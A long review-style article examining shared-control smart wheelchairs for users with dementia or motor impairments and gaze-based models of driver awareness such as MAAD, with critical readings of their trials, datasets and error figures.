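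Replacing separate modes with probabilities removes the sudden switch, but the user can't see the probabilities. In Carlson and Demiris's chair, the same push on the joystick produces different movements depending on a score that changes every moment. A user who doesn't know this may also "correct" the chair, and software that infers intention from the joystick will treat the correction as evidence of a new goal. RADHAR's designers hoped that the chair and its user would learn from each other. This could work, but when both adapt at the same time, each can end up continually adjusting to the other's changes. A chair whose behaviour changes over months is also harder to get used to.

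Burdet's *Intention reading and intuitive shared control for mobility assistive devices* describes a design that needs much less inference. Someone sets up guide paths in software, the user chooses where to go and controls the speed, and the chair guides the steering along the path. Users can bend the path to get around an obstacle. Burdet reports that people with cerebral palsy or brain injuries who at first could not use a powered chair could drive safely with this guidance, and that some improved so much that it faded away without their noticing. He argues that users want help driving themselves rather than a chair that drives them. However, the chair can only help where a path exists.

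### Chairs for people who may forget the route

The designs described so far are for users who know where they want to go but have trouble getting there. Many older adults in long-term care have dementia and may forget their destination or fail to notice an obstacle. Care homes often keep them out of powered chairs for safety. Researchers in Toronto and British Columbia, among them Alex Mihailidis, Pooja Viswanathan, Rosalie Wang and Tuck-Voon How, built chairs for this group that stop before a collision and speak to the user.

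The add-on by How and colleagues blocks movement towards obstacles and gives spoken suggestions for a way round. Its trial left it uncertain how reliably users follow those suggestions. Five people enrolled and three withdrew. Of the two who finished, one followed 76.5% of the correct suggestions and the other 56.4%. In bench tests, the add-on detected the obstacle in all 100 runs, but at only 0.16 m/s and without natural light. Collisions still occurred in the trial, partly because the camera could not cover the sides and back of the chair.

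A related chair called NOAH adds an estimate of the user's state of mind. *Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, by Viswanathan, Little and colleagues, describes how a camera tracks whether the chair is on the planned route, off it or stationary. From this, a probabilistic model estimates whether the user is aware of the route and responsive to prompts. An unaware user is more likely to take a detour or stop early, and a responsive one is more likely to do the right thing after a prompt. The software then chooses whether to do nothing, give a spoken direction or call a caregiver. For the trial, the researchers gave calling a caregiver a large penalty in the model, so that the software would favor prompting.

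This estimate covers awareness of the route only. A separate module stops the chair near obstacles, whatever the model concludes about the user.

Six care home residents, aged 66 to 97, drove NOAH through a maze of foam boards to find a stop sign. Each made eight runs with the system and eight without, in an order that varied between participants. The top speed was 0.25 m/s. The collision totals below are the published averages multiplied by eight.

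| Resident | Frontal collisions in 8 runs, without / with NOAH | Average route in metres, without / with NOAH |
|---|---|---|
| 1, aged 97, severe visual impairment | 64 / 11 | 18.2 / 11.3 |
| 2, aged 71 | 9 / 0 | 11.3 / 11.3 |
| 3, aged 66 | 1 / 0 | 13.9 / 11.3 |
| 4, aged 86 | 2 / 1 | 11.7 / 11.3 |
| 5, aged 91 | 4 / 1 | 18.9 / 11.9 |
| 6, aged 80 | 25 / 2 | 11.3 / 11.3 |

Collisions fell from 105 to 15, but residents 1 and 6 accounted for 89 of the 105. The route guidance mainly helped residents 1, 3 and 5, who had poor short-term memory. Only resident 1 clearly needed help with both collisions and routes. The foam boards may have inflated the collision totals, since people worry less about hitting something soft.

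Resident 6 drove with NOAH first and then without it. In the unassisted runs, she collided often at first and then less often. In *An Intelligent Powered Wheelchair for Users with Dementia*, Viswanathan, Little and colleagues (2012) suggest that she may have come to depend on the chair to avoid collisions, and that the chair may be a poor training tool. She may also have been new to driving without help, and one person's results can't separate these explanations.

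Several residents disliked being stopped. Resident 3 said during a run that "it's not going where I'm telling it to go". Resident 4 called the chair more "responsive" with the system off, and wanted to know why it was stopping. Neither of them had hit much without help, so they probably didn't need it most of the time. The stops also slowed three of the six residents on the course. In *Intelligent Wheelchairs for Cognitively-Impaired Older Adults in Long-Term Care*, Viswanathan, Little and colleagues reviewed four chairs and found the same frustration among users who were already good at avoiding obstacles. They recommended testing designs that steer the user round an obstacle. One of the other chairs used lights to show which way was clear, but users tended to push the joystick at random until the chair moved.

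### Wrong about the goal, wrong about what the user knows

A chair that misjudges the user's intention takes them somewhere they didn't want to go, or makes it hard to get where they did. The user can usually see the mistake as the chair approaches the wrong door. To correct it, they have to push against the chair or back out, which is difficult for people with a tremor or little strength, whose joystick movements are also the hardest to interpret.

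If the chair misjudges what the user is aware of, it can fail to warn them of a hazard they haven't noticed, or raise a false alarm that can block a move they wanted to make. A missed hazard is harder for the user to catch than a chair heading for the wrong door, since there may be no sign of the mistake until the chair reaches the edge of a step. NOAH gave false alarms when its software treated residents' deliberate stops as errors.

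NOAH's spoken directions were right about 87% of the time, and residents differed in how they responded to the wrong ones. The two who were confident of the route ignored more than 93% of the wrong prompts. The four who were less sure, and so needed directions most, followed between 25% and 60% of them. Resident 1 answered "no sense!" when a prompt would have sent her into an obstacle, but she tended to obey wrong prompts when nothing was visibly in the way.

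In NOAH these errors led only to detours, because the chair stopped for obstacles whatever the model estimated about the user. This seems a sensible way to use a doubtful estimate of awareness. It also explains the complaints, since the chair stopped even users who had already seen the obstacle.

### Recent designs

The CoNav Chair, from the University of Michigan and the University of Pittsburgh, has less to infer because the user picks a destination on a screen. The chair plans a route, which the user can adjust with the joystick at any time. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoNav Chair*, give the joystick more weight the more often the user moves it, on the assumption that frequent movements show a stronger wish to steer. This assumption may not hold for the people the chair is for. A tremor produces many joystick movements that the user doesn't intend, and a person using a sip-and-puff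 device may send very few commands but intend all of them.

So far the researchers have tested it on 21 adults without impairments. Each drove down a corridor with whiteboards and inflatable figures as obstacles, twice in each of three modes.

| | Manual | Autonomous | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total collisions | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Average time to finish | 92.1 s | 72.8 s | 72.5 s |
| Share of the time using the joystick | 61.2% | Not applicable | 14.0% |

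Shared control was much safer than letting the chair drive itself, but the autonomous mode was a weak comparison, with 158 collisions in 42 runs. The difference in collisions between shared and manual control was not significant (p = 0.126). All participants also used manual control first and shared control last, so practice could explain some of shared control's advantage. The reduction in joystick use is more persuasive evidence for shared control, at least for people who can already use a joystick well.

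*Eye-tracking for tailored autonomy* (Sprague, 2025) describes a University of Washington project in which Karen Leung and Anat Caspi study how people look around near autonomous machines, funded by a $300,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation. Volunteers wear eye-tracking glasses, and the researchers work out which objects each person treats as important for their safety. The aim is a wheelchair that learns, for example, whether its user likes to keep well away from pedestrians or is happy to pass close by, within fixed safety limits. As of April 2025, the team had not yet implemented the method on a wheelchair.

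This uses gaze to estimate comfort, which is different from intention and awareness. A user who looks at a pedestrian for two seconds may be nervous about passing, planning to stop and talk, or just aware that someone is in the way. The RADHAR project had also planned to check the driver's focus of attention, using a camera to estimate posture and facial expression. Either method would have to distinguish these cases before the chair could safely give the pedestrian more room, pull up beside them or leave the steering alone.

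## Estimating what a driver has noticed from gaze and video

Gopinath and colleagues tried to use gaze to estimate what drivers have noticed, which none of the wheelchairs described so far does. Their neural network, MAAD (Model for Attended Awareness in Driving), estimates which recently viewed things a person is "still likely to be physically aware of". All the experiments used road videos.

Older methods were cruder. Some treated a road user as noticed once the driver's gaze had come close enough or rested there long enough (Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee, 2020, *Measuring Driver Perception*). Another, the AttenD algorithm, keeps a single time buffer for the whole road, which runs down while the driver's eyes are off the road and refills when they return (Biswas, Gideon and colleagues, 2024, *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance*). A driver who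 spends three seconds looking at a lorry on the left could have a full buffer and still not have seen a pedestrian on the right. Gopinath and colleagues wanted a separate estimate for each part of the picture.

### The network's inputs and outputs

MAAD takes in four seconds of road video at five frames per second, the optical flow (how each part of the picture moves between frames), and an estimate of where the person was looking in each frame, with errors added to imitate an in-car camera. From these it produces two maps of the last frame.

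The gaze map shows where the person is probably looking now, and its values add up to 1. The awareness map gives every pixel its own value between 0 and 1. Several places can be close to 1 at once, since a person can be aware of both the car ahead and a cyclist while looking at neither.

Without any gaze input, the gaze map predicts where people in general would look. MAAD uses this knowledge to correct a noisy gaze estimate. If the estimate falls on empty tarmac beside a pedestrian, the network tends to move it onto the pedestrian. At the highest noise level tested, correction reduced the error from about 52 pixels to 22 in a frame 240 pixels wide. At the lowest noise level, it increased the error slightly, from 16 pixels to 18.

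This kind of correction is a safety risk because it may assume that a driver who is staring at the empty tarmac, lost in thought, has seen the pedestrian. The error overestimates the driver's attention, so it leads to misses.

### Five assumptions, turned into penalties

Training adjusts MAAD to reduce a total penalty over many clips. Gopinath and colleagues start from five assumptions about gaze and awareness, and the second leads to two penalties.

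| Assumption | What the training penalises |
|---|---|
| People look at particular things, not at random | A gaze map that gives a low probability to the places where the person really looked |
| People become aware of what they look at | Awareness below 1 at those places |
| Their capacity for attention is limited | A change in total awareness from one frame to the next |
| Awareness fades | Awareness that does not fall at a set rate |
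| Gaze and awareness maps are smooth | Sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, with more tolerance where the picture itself has an edge |
| Awareness moves with objects | Awareness that does not follow an object as it moves across the picture |

If M(x, t) is the awareness at pixel x in frame t, the penalty for low awareness at the places where the person looked is

Σ (M(x, t) − 1)²

The decay penalty covers every pixel and frame:

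Σ [(1 − ε) × M(x, t) − M(x, t+1)]²

Here ε is the share of awareness that should disappear in each frame. Gopinath and colleagues set it to 0.2, so this penalty is zero when awareness falls by a fifth every 0.2 s. The capacity penalty compares the totals for whole frames:

Σ over t of [Σ over x of M(x, t) − Σ over x of M(x, t+1)]²

This penalty encourages the total amount of awareness to stay steady, without setting how much a person can be aware of. Another penalty compares the map with ratings from people who guessed what the viewer had noticed. The penalties apply only during training, so in a car the finished network would just produce the maps.

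### One pedestrian over one second

In this invented example, a driver looks at a pedestrian and then at the car ahead. To keep the sums short, the pedestrian and the car each take up one pixel, and awareness of everything else is zero. The awareness values for the pedestrian follow the decay rule exactly.

| Time | Driver looks at | Pedestrian | Car ahead | Total | Capacity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
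| 0.0 s | Pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | |
| 0.2 s | Car | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 s | Car | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 0.026 |
| 0.6 s | Car | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 0.016 |
| 0.8 s | Car | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.010 |
| 1.0 s | Car | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.007 |

When the driver looks at the car, the total jumps by 0.3, which adds a penalty of 0.09. Lowering the pedestrian's estimate to 0.50 would keep the total level, but it would break the decay rule and add the same penalty. If both penalties have equal weight, the combined penalty is lowest, at 0.045, when the pedestrian's estimate for that frame is 0.65. Looking at the car therefore lowers the estimate for the pedestrian faster than forgetting alone would.

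Suppose a rater thinks the driver is probably still aware of the pedestrian after one second. That answer counts as 0.75, so a map value of 0.33 would give a squared error of (0.75 − 0.33)², or about 0.18. Training on the ratings raises the value and the decay penalty lowers it, so the network is likely to settle on a value in between.

The pedestrian is also walking, so the driver's estimated awareness of them has to move across the picture with them. The motion penalty uses optical flow to find where each pixel went, then compares awareness there with awareness at the old position. The printed decay formula instead compares the pixel the pedestrian has just left with whatever is there now. The motion penalty has its own fading factor, which the paper describes as close to 1 but lists as 0.5 in the training settings. The lower value would halve awareness every fifth of a second.

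Even the slower rate halves awareness in about 0.6 s, which looks too fast for a driver's memory of a pedestrian. *Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, by Biswas, Gupta and colleagues, provides some evidence from a simulator in which drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a road user. Their network predicted what drivers had noticed with about 72% accuracy given ten seconds of gaze history and 65% given five, so glances from more than five seconds earlier still seemed to matter. Making older gaze points fainter also raised accuracy, from 70% to 72%. But the button presses don't measure how fast people forget, because an object stayed labeled as noticed once the driver had pressed the button for it.

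An awareness map of the video image also cannot represent things the driver remembers but can no longer see. In one of MAAD's examples, a bus hides a car that the viewer had been looking at. The map then shows awareness of only the bus, and shows some awareness of the car again once the car reappears.

### Who watched the videos, and who rated them

The road videos come from DR(eye)VE, an earlier collection of real drives. Gopinath and colleagues recorded gaze again in a laboratory because the in-car recordings had accumulated large measurement errors. Twenty-three licensed drivers aged 20 to 55 watched the videos with their heads in a chin rest while a tracker recorded their gaze to within half a degree. Their task was to supervise the car as a safety driver might, flagging anything risky. This produced 24.5 hours of gaze data from 6.2 hours of video.

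In 70% of the recordings, viewers watched plain video. In the other 30%, they watched it blurred or upside down, looked only at the road and not at cars or people, or read snippets of text that appeared over the picture. The researchers hoped these variations would imitate some of the ways real drivers' attention varies.

Other people then rated 53,983 clips of about ten seconds each. Two circles showed where the viewer was looking, the inner one matching the small area of sharpest vision and the outer one four times as wide. At the end of each clip a red cross appeared, and the rater judged whether the viewer was aware of that spot, choosing one of five answers from "definitely not aware" to "definitely aware". The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

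The raters saw ten seconds of gaze, but the network receives only four. A rater could therefore take into account a viewer's glance at a cyclist seven seconds before the end, which would be missing from the network's input.

According to *CoCAtt* (2021), which introduces another dataset of driver attention, the DR(eye)VE videos also average only about one car per frame and include few interesting scenarios. Gopinath and colleagues partly dealt with this by training on eight urban videos, but those probably still had few moments when failing to notice something would have mattered.

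### How well the map matched the ratings

The researchers scored the map by its mean squared error against the ratings, so 0 is perfect. They compared it with filtered gaze, which blurs each past gaze point, moves it with the optical flow and adds the points up. At a noise level of 0.1, MAAD's error was 0.138 and filtered gaze's was 0.425. They also retrained MAAD with individual penalties removed.

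| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Filtered gaze | 0.425 |
| MAAD without the raters' labels | 0.262 |
| MAAD without the penalty for low awareness where the person looked | 0.199 |
| MAAD without the motion penalty | 0.159 |
| MAAD, complete | 0.138 |
| MAAD without the decay penalty | 0.073 |

Filtered gaze is a weak baseline. Its error is 0.425, while always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. If raters had used all five answers equally often, always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.125, slightly lower than MAAD's. Gopinath and colleagues report that few raters were truly unsure, so the error from always answering 0.5 is probably higher than 0.125, but MAAD's advantage over it is at most about 0.1.

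Removing the decay penalty, which models forgetting, roughly halved the error. Gopinath and colleagues still reject that version because its awareness estimates spread across the image and greatly exceeded what viewers had noticed. A warning system using it would stay silent too often. The error score doesn't capture this overestimation because it checks only one spot per clip, and the average rating was fairly high, at about 0.64. The chosen decay rate may also have been too fast to match the judgments of the raters, who may have assumed that people remember a car for several seconds.

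MAAD's error stays between 0.135 and 0.140 whether the gaze input is slightly or very noisy. The network may correct noisy gaze well, or it may rely heavily on the video and predict what a typical viewer would notice. Running MAAD on one person's video with another person's gaze would help show which explanation is right.

The reading-text example suggests that gaze does matter. At first the viewer looks straight ahead, and the map shows awareness of the car in front. When the viewer starts reading text in the corner of the picture, the map highlights both places for a while, then the highlight on the car disappears as the reading continues. This is the expected result, though nobody asked the viewer whether they had forgotten the car.

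The network depended on having seen each type of distraction in training:

| Viewing condition | Average rating | Error when trained on all conditions | Error when trained on plain viewing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain video | 0.719 | 0.139 | 0.110 |
| Blurred | 0.657 | 0.140 | 0.220 |
| Upside down | 0.674 | 0.166 | 0.231 |
| Looking only at the road | 0.542 | 0.114 | 0.171 |
| Reading text | 0.593 | 0.132 | 0.211 |

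A network trained only on plain viewing did about twice as badly on viewers who were reading text laid over the road video. Even that distraction was mild, since a driver reading a phone looks away from the road altogether. Real drivers also get distracted in ways that no laboratory has recorded.

An error of 0.138 means the map typically misses the rating by about 0.37, or one and a half steps on the five-point scale. In the earlier example of the stopped car, the driver's car should warn if there is more than a 0.02 chance that the driver has not seen the stopped car. If the awareness value is treated as a probability, the driver's car could stay silent only if the map gave the stopped car at least 0.98. The map is too imprecise to justify that much confidence, so the warning would have to sound nearly every time. The map would be more useful for decisions where a needless intervention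 is almost as bad as a miss.

### Ratings are not awareness

The raters guessed what the driver had noticed, and their instructions allowed a "yes" only if the cross had been near the inner circle at some point in the clip. This more or less defines awareness as having looked at something, so agreement with the ratings can't show that people notice what they look at or miss what they don't look at.

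Stapel and colleagues tested this on real roads. Thirteen drivers made 91 left turns at busy junctions in Delft, in a car that tracked their eyes and the other road users. After each turn they parked and tried to pick out the road users they had met from a set of pictures that included decoys. The drivers' gaze had come within 2 degrees of 72.8% of the road users that mattered for the turn, but they recognised only 36.1% of them. Gaze could predict which road users were relevant, but not which ones the driver would recognise.

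Drivers also recognised 18% of the road users that their gaze had never come within 10 degrees of. MAAD's raters would have had to label these road users unnoticed. Gopinath and colleagues deliberately left out peripheral vision. They argued that hazards strongly attract the eyes, so a driver who never looks at one has probably missed it. This may hold for a child running into the road, but it's less convincing for a cyclist riding steadily alongside, whom the driver can keep track of without looking directly.

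The Delft test depends on memory, because drivers had to recognise pictures a minute later. A driver may have been fully aware of a cyclist during the turn and forgotten them by the time the car was parked. Some of the 18% may have been lucky guesses, and the sample was limited to men from one university department. I think the result still counts against treating gaze as a direct measure of awareness, because recognition rates were low for things drivers looked at as well as things they didn't.

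Better cameras would not fix this. Cameras in cars are also much less precise than MAAD's laboratory tracker. The Delft car used four cameras, and its gaze estimates were typically accurate to 1.2 degrees. At 50 m that is an error of about a metre, which is enough to mistake a glance at a parked car for a glance at the pedestrian beside it.

### What Toyota did next

Toyota Research Institute applied for a patent on the training method in March 2020 and received it in May 2022. The patent, *Methods and system for predicting driver awareness of a feature* (McGill, Rosman and colleagues, 2022), describes a network that predicts awareness from gaze and learns by comparing its prediction with an "awareness indication" for the same video. The institute has also released MAAD's code and data. In *What We Do*, the institute lists MAAD among its projects and describes warning and intervention systems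 as the "customers" for this research. It mentions passing technology to Woven by Toyota but does not say that any car on sale uses MAAD.

The most direct follow-up is a 2024 study by Biswas and colleagues, a collaboration between the institute and Carnegie Mellon University. It studies forward collision warnings, which sound when the car gets too close to the one in front. It used data from 37 people who each drove a car with these warnings around Boston for four weeks. Observers rated 1,873 of the 2,033 warnings (92%) as a nuisance or unlikely to have preceded a crash.

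Instead of letting awareness fade, Biswas and colleagues assume that drivers remember the car ahead but that their memory goes out of date. A driver who looks away is assumed to believe that the car is still moving at the speed it had when they last saw it. The system adds the following to the distance at which it warns:

1.8 × (speed the driver assumes − actual speed)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s when the driver looks down at a phone, and the car ahead then slows to 20 m/s. The warning distance grows by 18 m, and because the gap is closing at 10 m/s, the warning comes 1.8 s sooner. Looking away would not have changed the warning if the car ahead had kept its speed, and would have delayed it if that car had sped up. This approach also comes closer to Endsley's third level, projection, because it estimates what the driver expects to happen next.

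The researchers picked 60 of the recorded warnings, including 32 in which the driver was distracted. Three observers watched video of the road and the driver and judged whether each warning was needed. The published rates are consistent with 15 needed warnings and 31 unneeded ones, which account for 46 of the 60. The counts below are calculated from those rates.

| Method | Needed warnings given (of 15) | Needless warnings given (of 31) |
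|---|---|---|
| The cars' own system | 15 | 31 |
| Standard stopping-distance formula | 6 | 5 |
| The same formula, adjusted for attention | 11 | 9 |
| AttenD, using gaze only | 9 | 12 |
| AttenD, combined with traffic risk | 1 | 0 |
| Neural network, adjusted for attention | 14 | 26 |

The significant reduction in false alarms that Biswas and colleagues report is relative to the cars' own system, which sounded every time because the researchers chose only cases where it had. Compared with the standard formula, the adjusted version gave four more false alarms and caught five more of the cases that needed a warning. At the penalties used earlier (2 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss), the adjusted version does better in this sample, though the numbers are small. The sample also leaves out most of the harmless situations a driver meets, so it can't show how many extra false alarms there would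 be in a month of driving.

A person watching the video judged when the driver was looking at the car in front, so the gaze information was better than what a car would have. Adjusting for inattention did not fix some of the remaining errors, because those drivers were looking at the road and still did not act.

### Other work on gaze and awareness

Several recent projects work on estimating gaze, the step before inferring awareness. *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) uses the road scene along with the driver's face, much as MAAD does when it cleans up a noisy gaze signal. *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human-Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts* (2026) estimates gaze when the camera loses track of the eyes, using the driver's earlier gaze and head movements and the view of the road. These estimates may be least reliable when they matter most, since the camera can lose the eyes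 because the driver has turned away.

Other groups work out which object the driver is looking at. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) matches the driver's face against the vehicles, pedestrians and signs in view, and can also indicate that the driver is looking at none of them. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) identifies the type of object at the gaze point, and *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) links a camera facing the driver with one facing the road. Objects are more practical than a map of pixels for a warning system, which has to warn about something in particular. But these outputs describe where the driver is looking at one moment, not whether the driver remembers a cyclist they looked at two seconds ago.

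Two projects go further than MAAD. The system in *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calculates the probability that the driver has looked at each vehicle, then uses a separate module to model how the driver interprets the scene and expects it to develop. Roth, Stapel and colleagues estimate whether a driver and a pedestrian who might cross are aware of each other. A pedestrian who has seen the car may wait at the kerb, which would make a warning to the driver unnecessary.

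Gopinath and colleagues did not test any interventions, and their viewers had no control over the car in the video. Biswas and colleagues worked from recordings, so no driver received their adjusted warnings. Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that findings about drivers' attention may not carry over once the car's assistance changes how people drive. For example, a network trained on people who had no assistance could misread the gaze of drivers who have come to rely on warnings and look around less.

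## Warning drivers only about what they have missed

To warn a driver only about pedestrians they have missed, a car must estimate whether the driver is aware of each pedestrian and have a rule for turning those estimates into warnings. By contrast, the attention monitors in cars on sale mostly react to long glances away from the road. Researchers have tried selective warnings in simulators, and the simplest rules depend on where the driver has looked.

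### A warning that ends when the driver looks

*Towards Everyday Virtual Reality through Eye Tracking* (Bozkir, 2021) describes a test of one such rule. Sixteen people drove along a virtual city road with a 90 km/h speed limit, and a pedestrian stepped off the pavement when the car was about 45 m away. For eight of the drivers, a red cue appeared around the pedestrian when the car was about 77 m away, and disappeared once the driver's gaze had stayed within 5 m of the pedestrian for about 0.85 s. The other eight got no warning.

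The warned drivers kept a greater distance from the pedestrian (p ≈ 0.0006), and none of them braked fully. Five of the unwarned drivers did, and one hit the pedestrian. The early warning therefore helped, but the test can't show whether it was safe to switch it off, because no group had a warning that stayed on.

The rule can end the warning too soon. At 90 km/h a car covers 21 m in 0.85 s, so a driver who looked at the pedestrian as soon as the cue appeared would have switched it off about 56 m away, 11 m before the pedestrian moved. That driver had seen someone standing on the pavement but might not have expected them to step out, and Bozkir describes no way for the cue to come back. The 5 m margin is also wide. It covers 3.7 degrees on either side of the pedestrian at 77 m and 14 degrees at 20 m, so a driver looking at a parked van 4 m from the pedestrian would end the warning too.

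Requiring 0.85 s of looking can also lead to unnecessary warnings. A driver who checked the pedestrian from 90 m, before the cue appeared, still gets the cue. So does a driver who tracks the pedestrian in peripheral vision, or one who takes two half-second glances with a look in the mirror between them (if the 0.85 s has to be unbroken). Requiring 1.5 s would warn more absent-minded drivers but also annoy more attentive drivers.

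### Which road user the driver is looking at

Bozkir's software had the pedestrian's exact position, and the eye tracker was inside the headset. In a car, cameras have to measure both the pedestrian's position and the driver's gaze from further away. At 50 m, a gaze error of 1 degree moves the estimated gaze point about 0.9 m sideways, while a pedestrian half a metre wide takes up only about 0.6 degrees. The average errors below come from *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, which tested one gaze estimator under several conditions.

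| Condition | Average error | Sideways error at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| After each person had looked at 25 dots on a screen, in the same sitting | 0.38° | 0.3 m |
| New people, no personal calibration | 4.1° | 3.5 m |
| New people and a different image collection from the training one | 6.9° | 6.1 m |
| Varied indoor and outdoor scenes | 10.5° | 9.3 m |

Without calibration, a typical error at 50 m is about the width of a traffic lane, enough to confuse the car ahead with the one beside it.

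The system can partly make up for this by considering what people tend to look at. It divides the road image into objects and background regions, scores each one by its distance from the estimated gaze point, and multiplies the score by a weight for its type, such as 1.5 for a person, 1.4 for a car, 1.0 for the road and 0.5 for the sky. The weights matter more when several candidates are about equally close. In the laboratory, where participants looked at objects on request, distance alone picked the right target 76% of the time, while the full method did so 96% of the time.

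The weights also bias the system towards not warning. With the laboratory settings, if a gaze point lands on the road within about half a degree of a pedestrian's outline (about 0.4 m at 50 m) and nothing else is nearby, the system counts the driver as looking at the pedestrian. This is a reasonable correction for noisy gaze, but, like MAAD's correction, it makes the system more likely to stay silent when the driver has not seen the pedestrian.

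On real roads the accuracy was lower. In recordings of 28 drivers wearing eye-tracking glasses, the system correctly identified what the driver was looking at in 81% of frames for cars, 64% for people and 47% for traffic lights. The figure for people rests on only 101 frames. Always answering "road" would have scored slightly higher than the system's overall accuracy of 85%, because the drivers were looking at the road surface in 86% of the scored frames. The system had also calibrated itself on 30% of the frames from each drive, using the glasses' readings. Ordinary drivers don't wear the glasses, so a car would need some other way to calibrate.

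Even with a perfect gaze point, software would sometimes misidentify the object a driver was looking at. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* tested how well software could name objects in street photographs from 1,355 points placed on them by hand. A fast object detector correctly identified 93% of the cars but only 57% of the traffic lights. A large vision-language model, which answers questions about images, identified 82% of the traffic lights but took about 14 seconds per image, during which a car at 30 m/s would travel more than 400 m.

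*TransGaze-Object* skips the separate gaze point, on the argument that knowing the possible targets in advance should improve the estimate.

### Stopping the simulation to ask

To learn how looking relates to noticing, researchers need a record of what drivers noticed. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which experimenters freeze a simulated drive, remove the road users from the picture and ask the driver where they were. Drivers can't prepare for the questions, and they answer while the scene is still fresh in their memory, unlike the drivers in Delft, who had to park first.

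Zhu, Misu and colleagues at the Honda Research Institute trained a model on SAGAT answers in *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021). Their 44 participants steered and pedalled along with a video that paused eight times at junctions. Each participant had to place 28 road users in total, which gave 1,232 answers. In 55.8% of these, the participant had not been aware of the road user.

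A simple rule counted a road user as noticed if the gaze had stayed within 2.5 degrees of it for more than 120 ms. It was right 54.9% of the time, slightly worse than always answering "not noticed". Zhu and colleagues improved on this in stages:

- A model using the gaze distance to each road user, along with its size and position, reached 62.0%.
- Adding properties such as contrast, movement and whether the road user would cross the car's path raised accuracy to 69.9%.
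- Adding the time since the gaze was last nearby, and how long it stayed there, for four distances out to 15 degrees gave 71.5%. This let peripheral vision count.
- Adding a limit on memory gave 72.4%.

The largest gain came from information about the road users themselves. It helps predict which ones people in general overlook, but is less informative about the particular driver. Human annotators supplied some of this information, which a car would have to determine automatically.

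The memory limit follows the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. One model ranks everything in the scene by how likely the driver is to be aware of it. A second model then receives a memory score for each road user,

M = tanh(R − 7)

where R is its rank. The third-ranked road user scores −0.999, the eighth 0.76 and the tenth 0.995, so the formula comes close to sorting the scene into remembered and forgotten. It corrected only about 11 more answers out of 1,232, and another measure of performance, the area under the curve, slipped from 0.768 to 0.762. The scenes contained 7.5 road users on average, so a limit of seven excluded few of them. A crowded city junction would be a better test.

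*Measuring and Predicting Driver Situation Awareness* (2024), a University of Washington thesis, reports that gaze features estimated from the road video alone worked about as well as eye-tracking data. Using these estimates would make a system cheaper, but the result is worrying for warnings, because the road video looks the same whether the driver is watching the junction or reading a message.

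A more basic limitation of SAGAT is that each pause shows what the driver knew at that moment but not when they learned it, and a warning system has to act before they learn it. Pausing more often would break up the drive. Two other methods leave the simulation running. In the Situation Present Assessment Method, drivers answer spoken questions and their answers are timed. With Daze, they answer on-screen questions about recent events, which means looking away from the road. Neither method covers every road user.

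Awareness can also be measured without asking drivers questions, but these measures can be too coarse. In *Quantitative Evaluation of driver's situation awareness in virtual driving*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) calculated awareness scores from gaze alone for 14 drivers on virtual roads without pedestrians or traffic lights. The overall score correlated fairly well (0.69) with how smoothly they drove. But it is a single number for a whole drive, so a car can't use it to decide which cyclist to point out.

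### A button press for every road user

In the simulator study mentioned earlier, Biswas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recorded what drivers noticed as they noticed it. Twenty people drove in a virtual-reality headset with two sets of four arrow buttons on the steering wheel. The left set was for vehicles and the right set for pedestrians and people on two wheels. As soon as drivers noticed a new road user, they pressed the arrow for its direction. For example, a driver who spotted a pedestrian on the left pressed the left arrow in the right-hand set.

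The software matched each press to a road user of that type, in that direction, that hadn't already been matched. The road user then counted as noticed, unless it left the driver's view for some time and came back. The 80 drives produced about 340 minutes of labels. Each route included at least one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian walking into the road behind a turning vehicle.

The buttons cover every road user and record when the driver first notices one. They don't interrupt the drive or require drivers to look away from the road. Biswas and colleagues decided against asking for short spoken descriptions such as "red vehicle", because drivers might look longer at a car to name its colour.

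Biswas and colleagues say that having drivers press buttons to report road users leaves natural gaze behaviour unaffected, but they don't report a comparison with people driving without the buttons. Drivers who have to report every road user will probably search for them more than usual. A driver who has seen a road user may also be too busy swerving to press a button. When a press could belong to more than one road user, people reviewing the recording chose between them, partly by looking at the driver's gaze, so those labels depend a little on the same gaze data that the model later uses to predict them.

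### Labelling the whole scene at once

The network of Biswas and colleagues takes two images of the same size. One shows the outlines of all the road users ahead. The other shows the last ten seconds of the driver's gaze as dots, with older dots fainter. Software first removes the rapid jumps between fixations, during which people take in almost nothing new. The network labels every pixel as noticed, unnoticed or background, and each road user gets the label most of its pixels have.

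The network processes the whole picture in one pass, which takes 11 ms however many road users there are. The Honda model, as Biswas and colleagues rebuilt it, processes road users separately, taking about 5 ms for each plus a fixed 5 ms, or 105 ms for a junction with 20 of them. Processing the whole scene at once also lets the network use the positions of other road users when it assesses one of them.

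The test used drivers who were not in the training data. Precision is the share of road users marked as unnoticed that the driver had not noticed, and recall is the share of unnoticed road users that the method found.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark everything as unnoticed | 53.0% | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Mark as noticed if gaze touched it in the last 10 s | 46.9% | 0.41 | 0.54 |
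| Honda model, rebuilt | 65.5% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Carnegie Mellon network | 72.3% | 0.73 | 0.77 |

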